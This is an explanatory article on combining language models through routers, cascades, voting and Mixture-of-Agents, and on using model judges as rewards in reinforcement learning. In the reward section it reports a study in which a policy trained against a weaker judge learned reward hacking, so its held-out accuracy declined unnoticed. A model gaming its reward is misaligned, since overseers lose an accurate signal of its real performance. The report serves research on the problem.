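# Combining language models and using them as judges in training

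## What are meta-models and model judges, and where do they enter training?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many systems now combine several models, using a meta-model to pick among them, merge their answers or direct their work. A model judge is a language model that grades an answer or compares two answers. Developers use its judgments as benchmark scores and as a training signal for other models.

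One reason to combine language models is that they have different strengths. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!*, a survey of the field, attribute this to differences in training data and architecture, and add that even models of one family come to differ after further training on mathematics, code or medicine. Combining models can also save resources. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, point out that a powerful model wastes resources on simple questions, while a small one may fail on hard ones. Judges are needed to assess answers because much of what people ask has no answer key.

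### One query, followed through each arrangement

Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord is keeping her deposit because of scuffed paint, and asks whether he can do that and what she should write to him.

A router examines the query before any model answers and sends it to only one model in the pool. A legal question, for example, might go to a mid-priced model that does well in that area. In a cascade, the cheapest model answers first, a check estimates the quality of its reply, and the query goes to a stronger model only if the reply looks inadequate.

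Three or four models, called proposers, each draft a full reply to the tenant. An aggregator then reads all the drafts and writes the final reply, which might take its explanation of deposit rules from one draft and its tone from another.

An orchestrator splits the job among other models, called workers. One worker might look up the tenancy rules where the tenant lives, a second might draft the letter, and a third might check the letter against the rules. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, classify this kind of system as "collaboration" because the models have distinct roles. They reserve "ensemble" for models that handle the user's query on equal terms.

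A judge takes the tenant's query and a reply and returns a score, or takes two replies and returns the better one. It never answers the tenant itself, but it can still be part of the other systems. For example, a cascade needs a way to decide whether the first reply is good enough, and a judge is one option.

### The training loop

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, and reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of post-training.

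In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt drawn from a dataset, the policy writes one or more answers, and each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, contrasts this with classic reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to balance a pole or play a game. With a language model, the whole answer usually counts as a single action and earns a single reward, however many tokens it contains. The reward also often comes from another model, which had to be trained and can be wrong, whereas in a game the reward is part of the environment.

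A second difference is that the policy does not start from nothing. It is already a capable model, and chasing reward without restraint can damage what it could do before. Developers therefore commonly maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the policy and the starting model give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets how much this divergence counts against reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

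The loop also needs a standard for what counts as a high score, since a 6 out of 10 is good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without it. The paper that introduced the method, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the policy write a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

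Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group's rewards. If four replies to the tenant score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the best reply more likely and those of the worst less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. A clipping rule limits how much the objective can gain from changing any one token's probability in a single round.

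Under this formula, a judge that scores every answer two points too high leaves the advantages unchanged, but errors that favour one answer in the group over another do change them. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps, so scores of 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4, even if the tenth of a point is only noise. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, or when the policy's answers have become too alike.

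The DeepSeekMath team originally used about 144,000 math questions, sampled 64 answers to each, and set the penalty weight β to 0.04. The trained model outperformed the model it started from on every benchmark compared, including some on subjects the reinforcement learning didn't cover. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many GRPO implementations have since removed the penalty by setting β to 0, which gives the reward more influence over training.

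### Where the reward comes from

GRPO accepts any number as a reward. Developers have three main sources for it.

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether the final answer matches the reference or the program passes its tests. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from the Tülu 3 project of 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the method famous. Such a check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it covers only what it tests, so a checker that compares final answers will pass a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning.

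Human feedback usually consists of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices to give each answer a score r. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r_a − r_b), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores are used in place of human judgments. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

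AI feedback uses a language model instead of a person to judge answers. The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, in which a model chose between two answers based on a written principle. Those choices trained a reward model, which was then used to train the policy. In more recent set-ups, the judge's verdict is itself the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked a judge for eight independent verdicts on each answer and used the share of favourable ones as the reward, so six favourable verdicts gave a reward of 0.75.

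Much of the appeal of model judges is their low price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same item from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier than AI data but less biased. Noise tends to average out over many examples, but bias does not. If a judge slightly over-rates long answers, it will do so every time, and the policy's answers will get longer. Some early papers claimed that AI feedback could replace human feedback completely, but they tested mostly on chat. Later work with broader tests got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Lambert thinks that human data is still needed, and that companies still treat it as a competitive advantage.

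The stronger reason for using judges is that many tasks can't be checked automatically. Kenton and colleagues mention summarising long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on value judgements. The tenant's letter is another example, because no string comparison can show whether a letter is firm without being rude. One compromise is to give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria to check, instead of asking for a single overall impression.

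Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers to measure how much accuracy is lost when a model judge replaces a direct check of the answer. With a verifiable reward, their policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 77%. With a weaker model as judge, it peaked at about 73% and then declined as training went on. This was a case of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is computed. On a task with no answer key, nobody would have noticed the decline.

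Developers often combine different sources of reward. DeepSeek's training of R1, for example, ends with a round of reinforcement learning that uses verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general conversation.

### Mixture-of-experts and weight merging

Two other techniques also go by the language of "combining models", and both differ from what a meta-model does.

Many language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers, and an ordinary layer includes one feed-forward network, a block that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has n such blocks. As *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes it, a router inside the layer activates k of them, commonly choosing again for each token, and the layer returns a weighted sum of the active blocks' outputs. Each "expert" is only part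 of a network and could not answer the tenant by itself.

Some papers treat the two kinds of routing as variants of one technique. *RouterEval* (2025) calls routing among whole language models a special type of mixture-of-experts that selects a single expert. *Model-GLUE* (2024) places the two on one scale, from mixing inside each layer to mixing complete models behind a router at the input. They still differ widely in practice. Mixing inside layers works only for models that share an architecture, while a router in front of complete models can choose among those of rival companies without access to their weights.

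Weight merging combines several models into one by averaging their parameters. If θ₁ to θₖ are the parameters of k models, the merged model has parameters α₁θ₁ + … + αₖθₖ, where the coefficients α add up to 1. Averaging makes sense only if parameters at the same position in each network do a comparable job, so the models need the same architecture and, in most cases, must have been fine-tuned from the same base model. Lu and colleagues give LLaMA and Qwen, two families of open models, as an example of models that current techniques cannot merge. After merging, the separate models are no longer needed, and the merged model handles every query.

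### How combining gets into training

Models are mostly combined when a system is in use. Chen and colleagues sort the methods by whether they act before, during or after the generation of an answer. Routers act before generation. Some systems act during it, for instance by averaging several models' probabilities for each next token, which first requires reconciling their different vocabularies. Aggregators and cascades act after one or more full answers exist. The combined models' weights usually stay unchanged. Combining models can also be part of training, in three ways.

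First, the meta-model itself needs training. Moslem and Kelleher describe some routers that are ordinary classifiers, fitted to records of which model did well on which query, and others trained by reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO. In the second kind, the router is the policy, choosing a model is the action, and the reward can be a weighted sum of answer quality and cost. A judge can also supply training data for a router. RouteLLM, which chooses between one strong and one weak model, learned from human votes on a public comparison site and from comparisons labelled by a language model. The extra labels improved the router substantially, and they also mean that its standard for a better answer comes partly from the judge.

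The second route uses several models' outputs to train one new model, the student, which is the only one users get. In the simplest version, the outputs form a dataset. Tülu 3's roughly one million instruction examples, for instance, came largely from a mix of models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In a newer version, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and specialist teachers score every token. A common implementation defines a token's advantage as log π_T − log π_S, where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to it. The advantage is positive when the teacher's probability is higher. With several teachers, each one's score is weighted according to the prompt, so the mathematics teacher can count more on a mathematics prompt. This is similar to what a router does, but it happens during training instead of afterwards.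 Lambert reports that nine specialists were used for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, all recent large models.

The third route is a reward that pools several judgements. The eight votes in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues are a limited case, because all eight came from one model. Repeated sampling reduces the randomness in a judge's verdicts but not its systematic errors. A panel of different models could cancel some of those errors, provided the members do not share them. Merging models is another way to pool judgements. Lu and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single scorer, so each training step needs no more compute than it would with one reward model.

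## How does a router choose which model answers?

A router trades quality against cost, and one formula describes most designs. For each query x, the router picks the model i with the highest value of

q̂ᵢ(x) − λ · ĉᵢ(x)

Here q̂ᵢ(x) is the expected quality of model i's answer, often the probability that the answer is correct, and ĉᵢ(x) is the expected cost of producing it. The weight λ sets how much quality must improve to justify each extra unit of cost. Wang, White and colleagues note in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) that this rule gets the highest expected accuracy for a given average budget if the estimates are accurate. Accurate estimates are difficult to get because neither number is known when the query arrives, and running every model to find out would cost more than the router could save.

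### A worked example

Suppose 70% of queries are easy and 30% are hard. A small model costs 1 unit per query and correctly answers 90% of the easy queries and 40% of the hard ones. A strong model costs 20 units per query and correctly answers 95% of the easy queries and 80% of the hard ones. Used alone, the small model is right on 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% of queries. The other rows are calculated the same way.

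| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the small model | 75% | 1 |
| Strong model for a random 30% of queries | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| Router that always recognises a hard query | 87% | 6.7 |
| Cascade with a perfect check of difficulty | 87% | 7 |
| Always the strong model | 90.5% | 20 |

The perfect router comes within 3.5 points of the strong model at a third of the cost. The strong model costs 19 extra units on every query, but it adds 40 points of accuracy on hard queries and only 5 on easy ones, so the router loses little by sending the easy ones to the small model. In the formula, any λ between about 0.003 and 0.021 produces this behaviour. A lower λ sends every query to the strong model, and a higher λ sends every query to the small one. The random mix costs the same as the router but scores 7 points lower because it doesn't take difficulty into account.

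Difficulty is only a stand-in for what matters here, which is how much the strong model adds. If both models failed on nearly all the hard queries, sending those queries to the strong model would waste money. Wang and colleagues make the point with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's capability θ and the query's difficulty d. The gain from using the stronger model is then

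σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

where σ is the logistic function again. The gain is largest when d lies halfway between the two capabilities, and it shrinks towards zero for very easy and very hard queries. Their data show the same pattern. With only a fifth of queries to escalate, they got 6.3 points more accuracy from the second-hardest fifth than from the hardest. Some routers therefore predict the gain directly. Moslem and Kelleher describe one for machine translation, RouteLMT, which estimates how much better the large model's translation would be than the small one's.

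### Predicting from the query alone

RouteLLM, published in 2024, is the best-known early router of this kind. Its predictor learns from records of which of two models gave the better answer, and estimates the probability that the strong model would beat the weak one on a new query. The operator sets a threshold α, and every query with a predicted win probability above α goes to the strong model. If the predictor estimates a probability of 0.35 for the tenant's deposit question and α is 0.5, the weak model answers her. Lowering α to 0.3 would send her question to the strong model, along with a larger share of all traffic.

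This is nearly the same rule as the formula above. With two models at fixed prices, the cost difference is constant and only the predicted advantage varies from query to query, so the router can choose by comparing that advantage to a cutoff. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) makes this connection explicitly. But a win probability measures how often the strong model wins, not by how much, so it overstates the value of a model that is only slightly better every time.

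The RouteLLM team tried four predictors, from a simple weighting of similar past queries to a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Moslem and Kelleher judge the most cost-effective to be matrix factorisation, which represents queries and models as short lists of numbers and scores how well they match. The routers also worked on pairs of models they had not been trained on, which is useful to anyone who replaces models every few months. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, they work less well on a new pair when its models differ in quality on different queries from the old pair.

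A predictor of this kind is fast and takes little compute because no model has to answer first, but it has little information to work with. Wang and colleagues trained a difficulty predictor on the internal activations of a 27-billion-parameter model, and ten times more training data did not make it better at ranking the queries within an unfamiliar dataset. They conclude that the predictor is probably limited by how much information a query contains about its own difficulty.

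### Checking the cheap answer first

A cascade can use more information because it looks at an actual answer. Later cascades followed the design of FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023. A small scoring model reads the query and the answer and estimates how reliable the answer is. If the score falls below a threshold, the next model in the sequence answers, and this repeats until an answer passes or the sequence ends. The designers use data with known answers to choose the order of the models and the thresholds, subject to a budget. In their tests, FrugalGPT matched GPT-4, then the strongest model available, at up to 98% lower cost.

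In the worked example the cascade costs 7 instead of 6.7 because every query runs on the small model, including the 30% that go on to the strong one, so the total is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7. If the check only detects difficulty, the extra 0.3 brings no benefit. If it instead detects wrong answers, it escalates only the 25% of queries that the small model gets wrong, and the cost falls to 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6. Accuracy is then at least 90.5%, the same as always using the strong model, and exactly 90.5% if the strong model gets right everything that the small one does. If the two models' errors are unrelated within each difficulty level, accuracy rises to 96%, because each model correctly answers most of the queries that the other gets wrong.

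No real check is perfect. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. The cascade then escalates 27.5% of queries, at a cost of 6.5. If the strong model again gets right everything that the small one does, accuracy is 87.4%, about the same as with the router that always recognises a hard query. So checking answers fairly well can work as well as knowing perfectly which queries are hard. However, users wait longer for escalated queries, because these go through two models in turn.

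The check can also use a judge's grade or the first model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave its tokens. BEST-Route, which Moslem and Kelleher also describe, tries to get a better answer from the small model before turning to another model. It can sample several answers from the small model, and a reward model picks the best.

### Learning by reinforcement

The designs so far need someone to choose the threshold or label the data. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, had the router learn from the consequences of its choices. Their router is itself a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with seven billion parameters. It can answer a query directly or call any of twelve other models, and it may then write its own answer from what comes back. The reward is

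R = s × (K − λC)

where s is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, K is a fixed bonus for success, C is the total cost of the calls and λ again weights cost. The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

In the worked example, suppose K is 30 and λ is 0.5. The reward for a correct answer is then 29.5 from the small model and 20 from the strong one, and the reward for a wrong answer is zero. The small model has the higher expected reward on easy queries (0.9 × 29.5 = 26.6, against 0.95 × 20 = 19), while the strong model has the higher expected reward on hard queries (16 against 11.8). If λ is 1, the strong model's reward for a correct answer falls to 10, and the small model has the higher expected reward on both easy and hard queries.

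Multiplying by s also means that a failed expensive call earns zero, the same as a failed cheap one, so the product rule doesn't reward the router for saving money on queries it will probably get wrong. If the strong model solves a query 5% of the time and the small model 1%, the product rule still favours the strong model, with a score of 1.0 against 0.3. The subtraction rule at the start of this section would choose the small model for most values of λ that separate easy from hard queries. Which rule is better depends on what users want when a correct answer is unlikely.

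Training clearly improved the seven-billion-parameter router. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the untrained version scored 57% at about half a cent per question, and the best trained version scored 83% at about a third of a cent. GPT-5 scored 84% in the same role, at nearly nine times the trained router's cost. But GPT-5-nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, was already good at mathematics and did about as well as the trained router without any training for the role. At these prices, it cost a little over half as much as the trained router on OlympiadBench, where it scored 82%, and also cost less on the MATH-500 benchmark, where both scored 94%.

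Cost was also hard to control with the weight λ. Qian and colleagues trained three versions with increasing λ, and the middle one often cost least. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it cost about 0.7 cents per question, compared with 1 cent for the version with the highest λ. They also report that the router came to simply read the query, pick a model and format the reply. It rarely adopted a returned answer unchanged, and it did not learn to switch models partway through or refine an answer over several calls, as an orchestrator would.

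### How routers do on independent tests

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouterArena*, compared twelve routers on about 8,400 queries from 44 subject categories. They ran 42 models on every query to establish its difficulty, and called a query hard if at most four of them got it right. Their main score combines accuracy A with a cost score C:

S = (1 + β)AC / (βA + C)

C runs on a logarithmic scale from 0 for the most expensive model to 1 for the cheapest. Each doubling of price lowers C by about 0.065. With β at 0.1, accuracy counts for much more than cost.

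An academic router, MIRT-BERT, scored highest at 67.3, just ahead of Microsoft's Azure router at 66.4. RouteLLM was ninth with 58.0. An ideal router that always picked a model with the right answer, where one existed, would have reached 90.9% accuracy, and all twelve routers were well below that. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to routers failing to detect when a small model was enough. One router, NIRT-BERT, cost four times as much as the best single model in its pool but was no more accurate.

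Many routers were also unstable. When Lu and colleagues reworded queries or added typos, vLLM's semantic router chose the same model only 35% of the time. RouteLLM never changed its choice, but neither would a router that sends every query to one model.

GPT-5 was the most accurate entry on easy, medium and hard queries, but its cost put it fifth on the main score and seventh overall. It was also the most widely used router in the test. OpenAI's system card of August 2025 describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. Its choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness and on signals from users, including when they switched models by hand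 and which responses they preferred.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5's router failed for part of launch day and made the model seem much less capable. Within a week, OpenAI had given users a menu with automatic, fast and thinking modes. Altman also reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, so the router increased free users' use of the expensive model. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had removed automatic routing from ChatGPT's Free and low-cost Go plans. Those users got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves.

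Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs compared six commercial routers, in 14 configurations, with a random choice between two good models at the same average cost. All the routers did worse than the random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 points, and the one with the smallest gap, vLLM's, had been fitted to the researchers' own training data. The routers' choices were at most weakly related to how hard a query was. Most routers sent nearly all questions from a given dataset to one model, which suggests that they chose by topic rather than difficulty. Several tended to send queries with short answers to the expensive models. This makes sense under the usual objective, because a short answer costs little even from an expensive model and still counts as one correct answer, but short-answer queries also tend to be easier.

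Router papers often sound more optimistic because they compare routers with always using the best model, rather than with choosing between models at random. In RouterArena, two routers cut cost by about 35% compared with the best model in their pools and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Random choice can also save money with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues' two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, differed by only 1.6 points in accuracy, and the cheaper one cost 96% less. Randomly sending just enough queries to the cheaper model to save 35% would lose about 0.6 of a point.

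When models are this similar, a router can gain almost nothing by choosing between them. Wang and colleagues' own two-model router responded to question difficulty but still did no better than chance on accuracy. They tested only single benchmark questions, with one answer sampled from each model, and real traffic may be different. They also note that choosing by topic helped in an older pool whose models were less alike. Still, their result suggests that someone building a router today should begin by finding the best cheap model, which may make the router unnecessary.

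### Routing collapse

Some routers have the more specific fault of spending a larger budget whenever they are given one, whether or not it helps. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) named this fault, and Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) changed the explanation in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, a revised version of the same study.

For each query, the routers in this study pick the model with the highest predicted quality among those that fit a per-query budget. On RouterBench, a benchmark with eleven models, several routers sent close to 100% of queries to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. An ideal router that chose the cheapest model when several were equally good sent fewer than 20% of queries to GPT-4.

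The worked example shows how this can happen even with accurate predictions. If the limit is 20 and only quality counts, the router picks the strong model even for easy queries, because it is right on 95% of them and the weak model on 90%. But for at least 85% of easy queries, both models give a correct answer, so spending the extra 19 units doesn't improve the result.

On RouterBench, 94.7% of test queries had equally good models at different prices. When two models are equally good, a small prediction error decides which one ranks first. The first version of the study attributed routers' drift towards the expensive model to these ties and errors. But random errors cannot explain the drift, because they should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one.

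Lai and colleagues therefore split a router's score for a model into two parts, an average over all queries and an adjustment for the query at hand. In a simulation with only random errors, the router chose the expensive model in about half of ties. Adding a small fixed bonus for generally stronger models raised that share to 79.3% on RouterBench, and shuffling the bonuses among the models brought it back to about half. Trained routers showed the same pattern. A regression router preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of ties. That share was 98.6% when the router used only its average scores and about half when it used only the query-specific adjustments.

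The cause, then, is that routers have a lasting bias towards strong models, which determines the choice when the query itself doesn't settle it. Regression produces this bias by pulling uncertain predictions towards each model's overall average. Nearest-neighbour routers, which look up how each model did on similar past queries, produce a similar bias when they average over many neighbours. A larger budget lets the router consider expensive models, but it doesn't create the bias.

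Removing the preference altogether would also discard useful information, because the strong model is better on some queries. Lai and colleagues' router, EquiRouter, learns to rank better models higher and to favor the cheaper one when two are about equally good. On RouterBench it matched the best single model at 89% of that model's cost, compared with 97.5% for the best earlier router. That 8.6% saving over the earlier router is about half the 17% reported in the first version of the study. The tie-breaking rule accounts for little of the saving, since the cost was still 89% without it. Most of the benefit came from learning rankings and from representing each query and model together.

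### When a judge labels the training data

RouteLLM supplemented human votes with a judge's comparisons. Moslem and Kelleher name two other routers, Hybrid LLM and Arch-Router, that learned only from preferences a language model had generated. A router trained on a judge's labels inherits the judge's errors because training adjusts its predicted probabilities to match those labels. It therefore estimates how often the judge will prefer the strong model, which may differ from how often the strong model is better.

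In the worked example, a fair judge would have almost no preference on easy queries, where both models are usually right. Suppose instead that the judge favors polished prose and picks the strong model 70% of the time. The router learns to predict 0.7 for easy queries, and with a threshold of 0.6 it sends them all to the strong model. The average cost rises from 6.7 to 20, for a gain of 3.5 points.

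The opposite error is harder to notice. A judge may miss a subtle mistake in a fluent answer from the small model and label the strong model unnecessary. If such labels lead the router to send half of the hard queries to the small model, accuracy falls from 87% to 81% and the average cost falls to 3.85. An operator who measures quality with the same judge would see the lower cost but not the lost accuracy. Collecting more labels from the judge doesn't help, because its bias doesn't average out.

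The size of this effect in deployed routers is an open question, but routers can depend heavily on their labels. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the small model was the label in 79.3% of cases, and the trained router sent nearly every query to that model. It wrongly sent 621 hard queries to the small model and made one error in the other direction. Routers trained on randomly shuffled labels behaved identically, so the original router had learned the proportion of labels and almost nothing about the queries. Its accuracy in choosing a model dropped to 39.2% on medical exam questions. A judge that skews the proportion of labels could cause the same behaviour in a router, even without getting any single comparison badly wrong.

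Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. xRouter's training tasks had answers that could be checked, but on a task like the tenant's letter, a judge would have to decide whether s is 1 or 0, and the router would learn to call whichever model that judge rates highest. Meta-Router, another system that Moslem and Kelleher describe, tries to correct the labels. It combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of biased comparisons that are easier to collect, and uses methods from causal inference to estimate and remove the bias. This correction depends on the trusted labels, so someone still has to establish which model gave the better answer for at least some queries.

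## When does merging several models' answers beat the best single one?

A router chooses a model before any answer is generated. With merging, several models answer the same query, and the system then takes a vote, picks one of the answers or writes a new one from all of them. Each extra model costs money on every query, so merging is only worthwhile if the merged answer beats the best single model's answer. A fairer test is whether it also beats the best model given the same number of attempts.

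### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three models are each right on 70% of questions and their errors are independent, meaning that one model's failure on a question makes the others no more likely to fail on it. The majority is right when all three models are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

A majority vote among five models that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would reach 83.7%. If three models with the same accuracy always fail together, the vote stays at 70%, because whenever one is wrong, the others are too. If the three are right or wrong together on a random half of the questions and independently on the other half, the vote reaches 74.2%.

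Voting also works best when the models are about equally accurate. If two models are right 70% of the time and a third is right 90% of the time, the majority is right on only 86.8% of questions, even with independent errors, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one. The third model does better alone whenever its accuracy is above about 84.5%.

These figures assume that all wrong votes go to the same answer. When a question has many possible answers, wrong votes may be scattered, and they then do less harm than when models make the same mistake. For example, two correct votes out of five win if the other three go to three different answers.

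### How often real models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

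Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures, so a panel of the strongest models tends to have the most overlap in its mistakes.

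Part of this overlap comes from the questions. Models that have little else in common pick the same tempting wrong option, which makes a vote less accurate. Errors in the answer key only distort the measurement, by making several correct answers look like a shared mistake. MMLU, the exam benchmark behind both leaderboards, contains such errors, and researchers have re-annotated 3,000 of its questions to fix them.

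*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. If each model were right only 30% of the time and their errors were independent, all 37 would miss about one question in 540,000. If the models had guessed at random on these 160 questions, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

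More recent models show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Weak models alone probably don't explain the vote's lower accuracy, since a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time if their errors were independent.

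At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that a better way of combining their answers would help much. On questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. A combining method also has to identify which answer is right, which is the hard part.

### Ranking the drafts, then fusing them

Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. Four drafts of the tenant's letter will all be different, so a system has to pick one or write a new one. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) did both, because no open model of the time was best at everything. Vicuna, the model that ranked first most often, did so on only 21% of 5,000 instructions.

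LLM-Blender collects answers from 11 models. For each pair of answers, a small ranking model reads both along with the query and scores which is better. Jiang and colleagues used pairs because good answers often differ only slightly, and such differences are hard to detect when a model scores each answer separately. Another small model then reads the query and the three top-ranked answers and writes a new one. This step matters because a system that only picks an answer can never do better than its best candidate.

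When ChatGPT ranked the answers from 12 methods, LLM-Blender's average rank was 3.2 and the best single model's was 3.9 (lower is better). However, about 93% of the reference answers in the dataset came from ChatGPT or GPT-4, and both of LLM-Blender's small models were trained on those references. Part of the gain may therefore come from producing answers that resemble ChatGPT's.

### Mixture-of-Agents

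*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) replaced the trained ranking and fusion models with a prompt. Several models, called proposers, answer the query. Each model in the next layer receives the query and all of those answers, then writes an improved answer. This can repeat for several layers, and in the last one a single aggregator model writes the final answer. The prompt includes a warning that some answers may be biased or wrong, and an instruction to refine them rather than copy them. Nothing needs training, so an operator can add a new model as soon as it comes out.

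The main version had three layers. The first two each used the same six open models, and the third used Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, for a total of 13 calls per query. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions scored by a model judge, it reached 65.1%. GPT-4o, the previous leader, scored 57.5%, and WizardLM, the best of the six open models, scored 51.3% alone. An aggregator also did much better when it wrote a new answer than when it only picked the best draft.

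Wang and colleagues concluded that different models make better proposers than one model sampled repeatedly. Their tests with two layers give a more mixed picture:

| Drafts given to Qwen1.5-110B | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.9% |
| One of its own | 47.8% |
| Six of its own | 56.7% |
| One from each of the six models | 61.3% |
| Six from WizardLM | 63.8% |

The mixture scored 17.4 points more than Qwen alone, but Qwen gained 12.8 of those points just from reading six drafts of its own. Six drafts from WizardLM did better than the mixture. However, WizardLM was a much weaker aggregator than Qwen, scoring only 52.9% when it combined the drafts of all six models. The best model for writing drafts may therefore not be the best one for combining them.

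### Sampling the best model repeatedly

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement, which they call Self-MoA, with the same benchmark, six models and aggregator. Merging six drafts from WizardLM scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for merging one draft from each model.

That 6.6-point gap is between two-layer systems. The original three-layer mixture scored 65.1%, almost the same as Self-MoA, but needed 13 calls instead of 7. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because what appear to be the same two set-ups scored 63.8% and 61.3% in the Mixture-of-Agents paper, only 2.5 points apart. In both papers, though, WizardLM's drafts alone worked better than the mixture.

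The explanation is a trade-off between quality and diversity. Adding different models makes the drafts more varied, but any model weaker than the best one lowers their average quality. Li and colleagues estimated how much each matters from about 70 combinations of drafts on each of three benchmarks with answer keys. The drafts came from three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They fitted the equation

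t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the accuracy of the final answers, q is the average accuracy of the proposers and d is the diversity of their drafts. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set really contains. Both q and d are in standard deviations, so α and β are directly comparable.

| Benchmark | α (quality) | β (diversity) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 2.6 | 1.8 |
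| CRUX, reasoning about code | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 4.7 | 2.8 |

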